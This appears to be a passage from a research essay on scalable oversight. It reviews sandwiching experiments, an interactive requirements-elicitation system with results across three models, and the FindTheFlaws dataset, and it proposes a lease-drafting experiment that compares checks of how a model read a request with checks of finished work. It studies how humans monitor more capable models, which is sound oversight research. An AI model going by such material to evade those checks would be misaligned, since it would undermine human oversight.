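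Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. With help from an unreliable chatbot, participants answered either 100 difficult exam questions or 100 questions about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did without it. The results cover only four people per task, because the researchers excluded one person from each group who did much better than the others without help. The questions also had fixed answers, so the experiment measured whether people could get correct information from the model, not whether it understood what they wanted.

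Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing a reading check in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. Their system helps people without programming expertise describe a website they want. It divides the project into a tree of smaller choices and asks mostly multiple-choice or ranking questions about each one. Users can also answer that they don't know or don't care. The system updates the tree after each set of answers and finally writes a detailed requirements document.

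In the main experiment, a simulated user answered questions about 37 websites. The table shows the share of the user's hidden requirements that each document met, as judged by another model.

| Model writing the document | No questions | Free conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

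The structured questions helped all three models, but Claude only slightly. Free conversation made the documents worse for two of the models. The researchers' headline improvement of 54% compares Gemini's score after structured questions with its unusually poor score after free conversation. Compared with asking no questions, Gemini's improvement was 19%.

Better documents also seemed to lead to better websites. Claude Opus 4.5 built sites from both kinds of document and judged that the sites met 34% of the requirements without questions and 66% with them. Only one real person tried the system, on 10 cases. Zhou and colleagues warn that the system could amplify an early misunderstanding, because later questions build on earlier answers.

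The experiment didn't include a group that checked the finished website instead. No published sandwiching experiment seems to have directly compared reading checks with outcome checks.

The lease could provide such a test. Participants without legal training would receive private instructions, such as to get a lease that lets them leave after two years or stay for ten, and would then ask the model for the lease in their own words. The researchers would randomly assign them to check the model's reading of the request, check the finished lease with help from a model critic, do both or do neither. Property lawyers would see the private instructions only at the end, when they judged whether each lease achieved what the participant wanted.

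Some leases should reflect a misreading of the task, such as ending the lease after two years. Others should contain an execution error, such as a right to leave that another clause makes unusable. If the argument for reading checks is correct, participants who check a short restatement should catch many of the misreadings, while those who check the finished lease should need a good critic to catch either kind of mistake. The researchers should also include correct leases to see how often people reject them or make them worse.

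Existing collections of flawed work could supply only part of the material. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains solutions to difficult problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, an invented language. Experts marked many of the errors, so researchers can test whether a reviewer has found the real flaw or rejected a bad answer for the wrong reason. But the experts also confirmed that the questions they marked as reliable were unambiguous, which makes those questions suitable for studying execution errors, not misreadings.

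The experiment would need about 150 independent cases in each group, many more than the earlier ones had, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in successful leases from 60% to 75%. Repeating it with stronger models and the same participants would show whether a reading check remains useful as the gap in ability grows.
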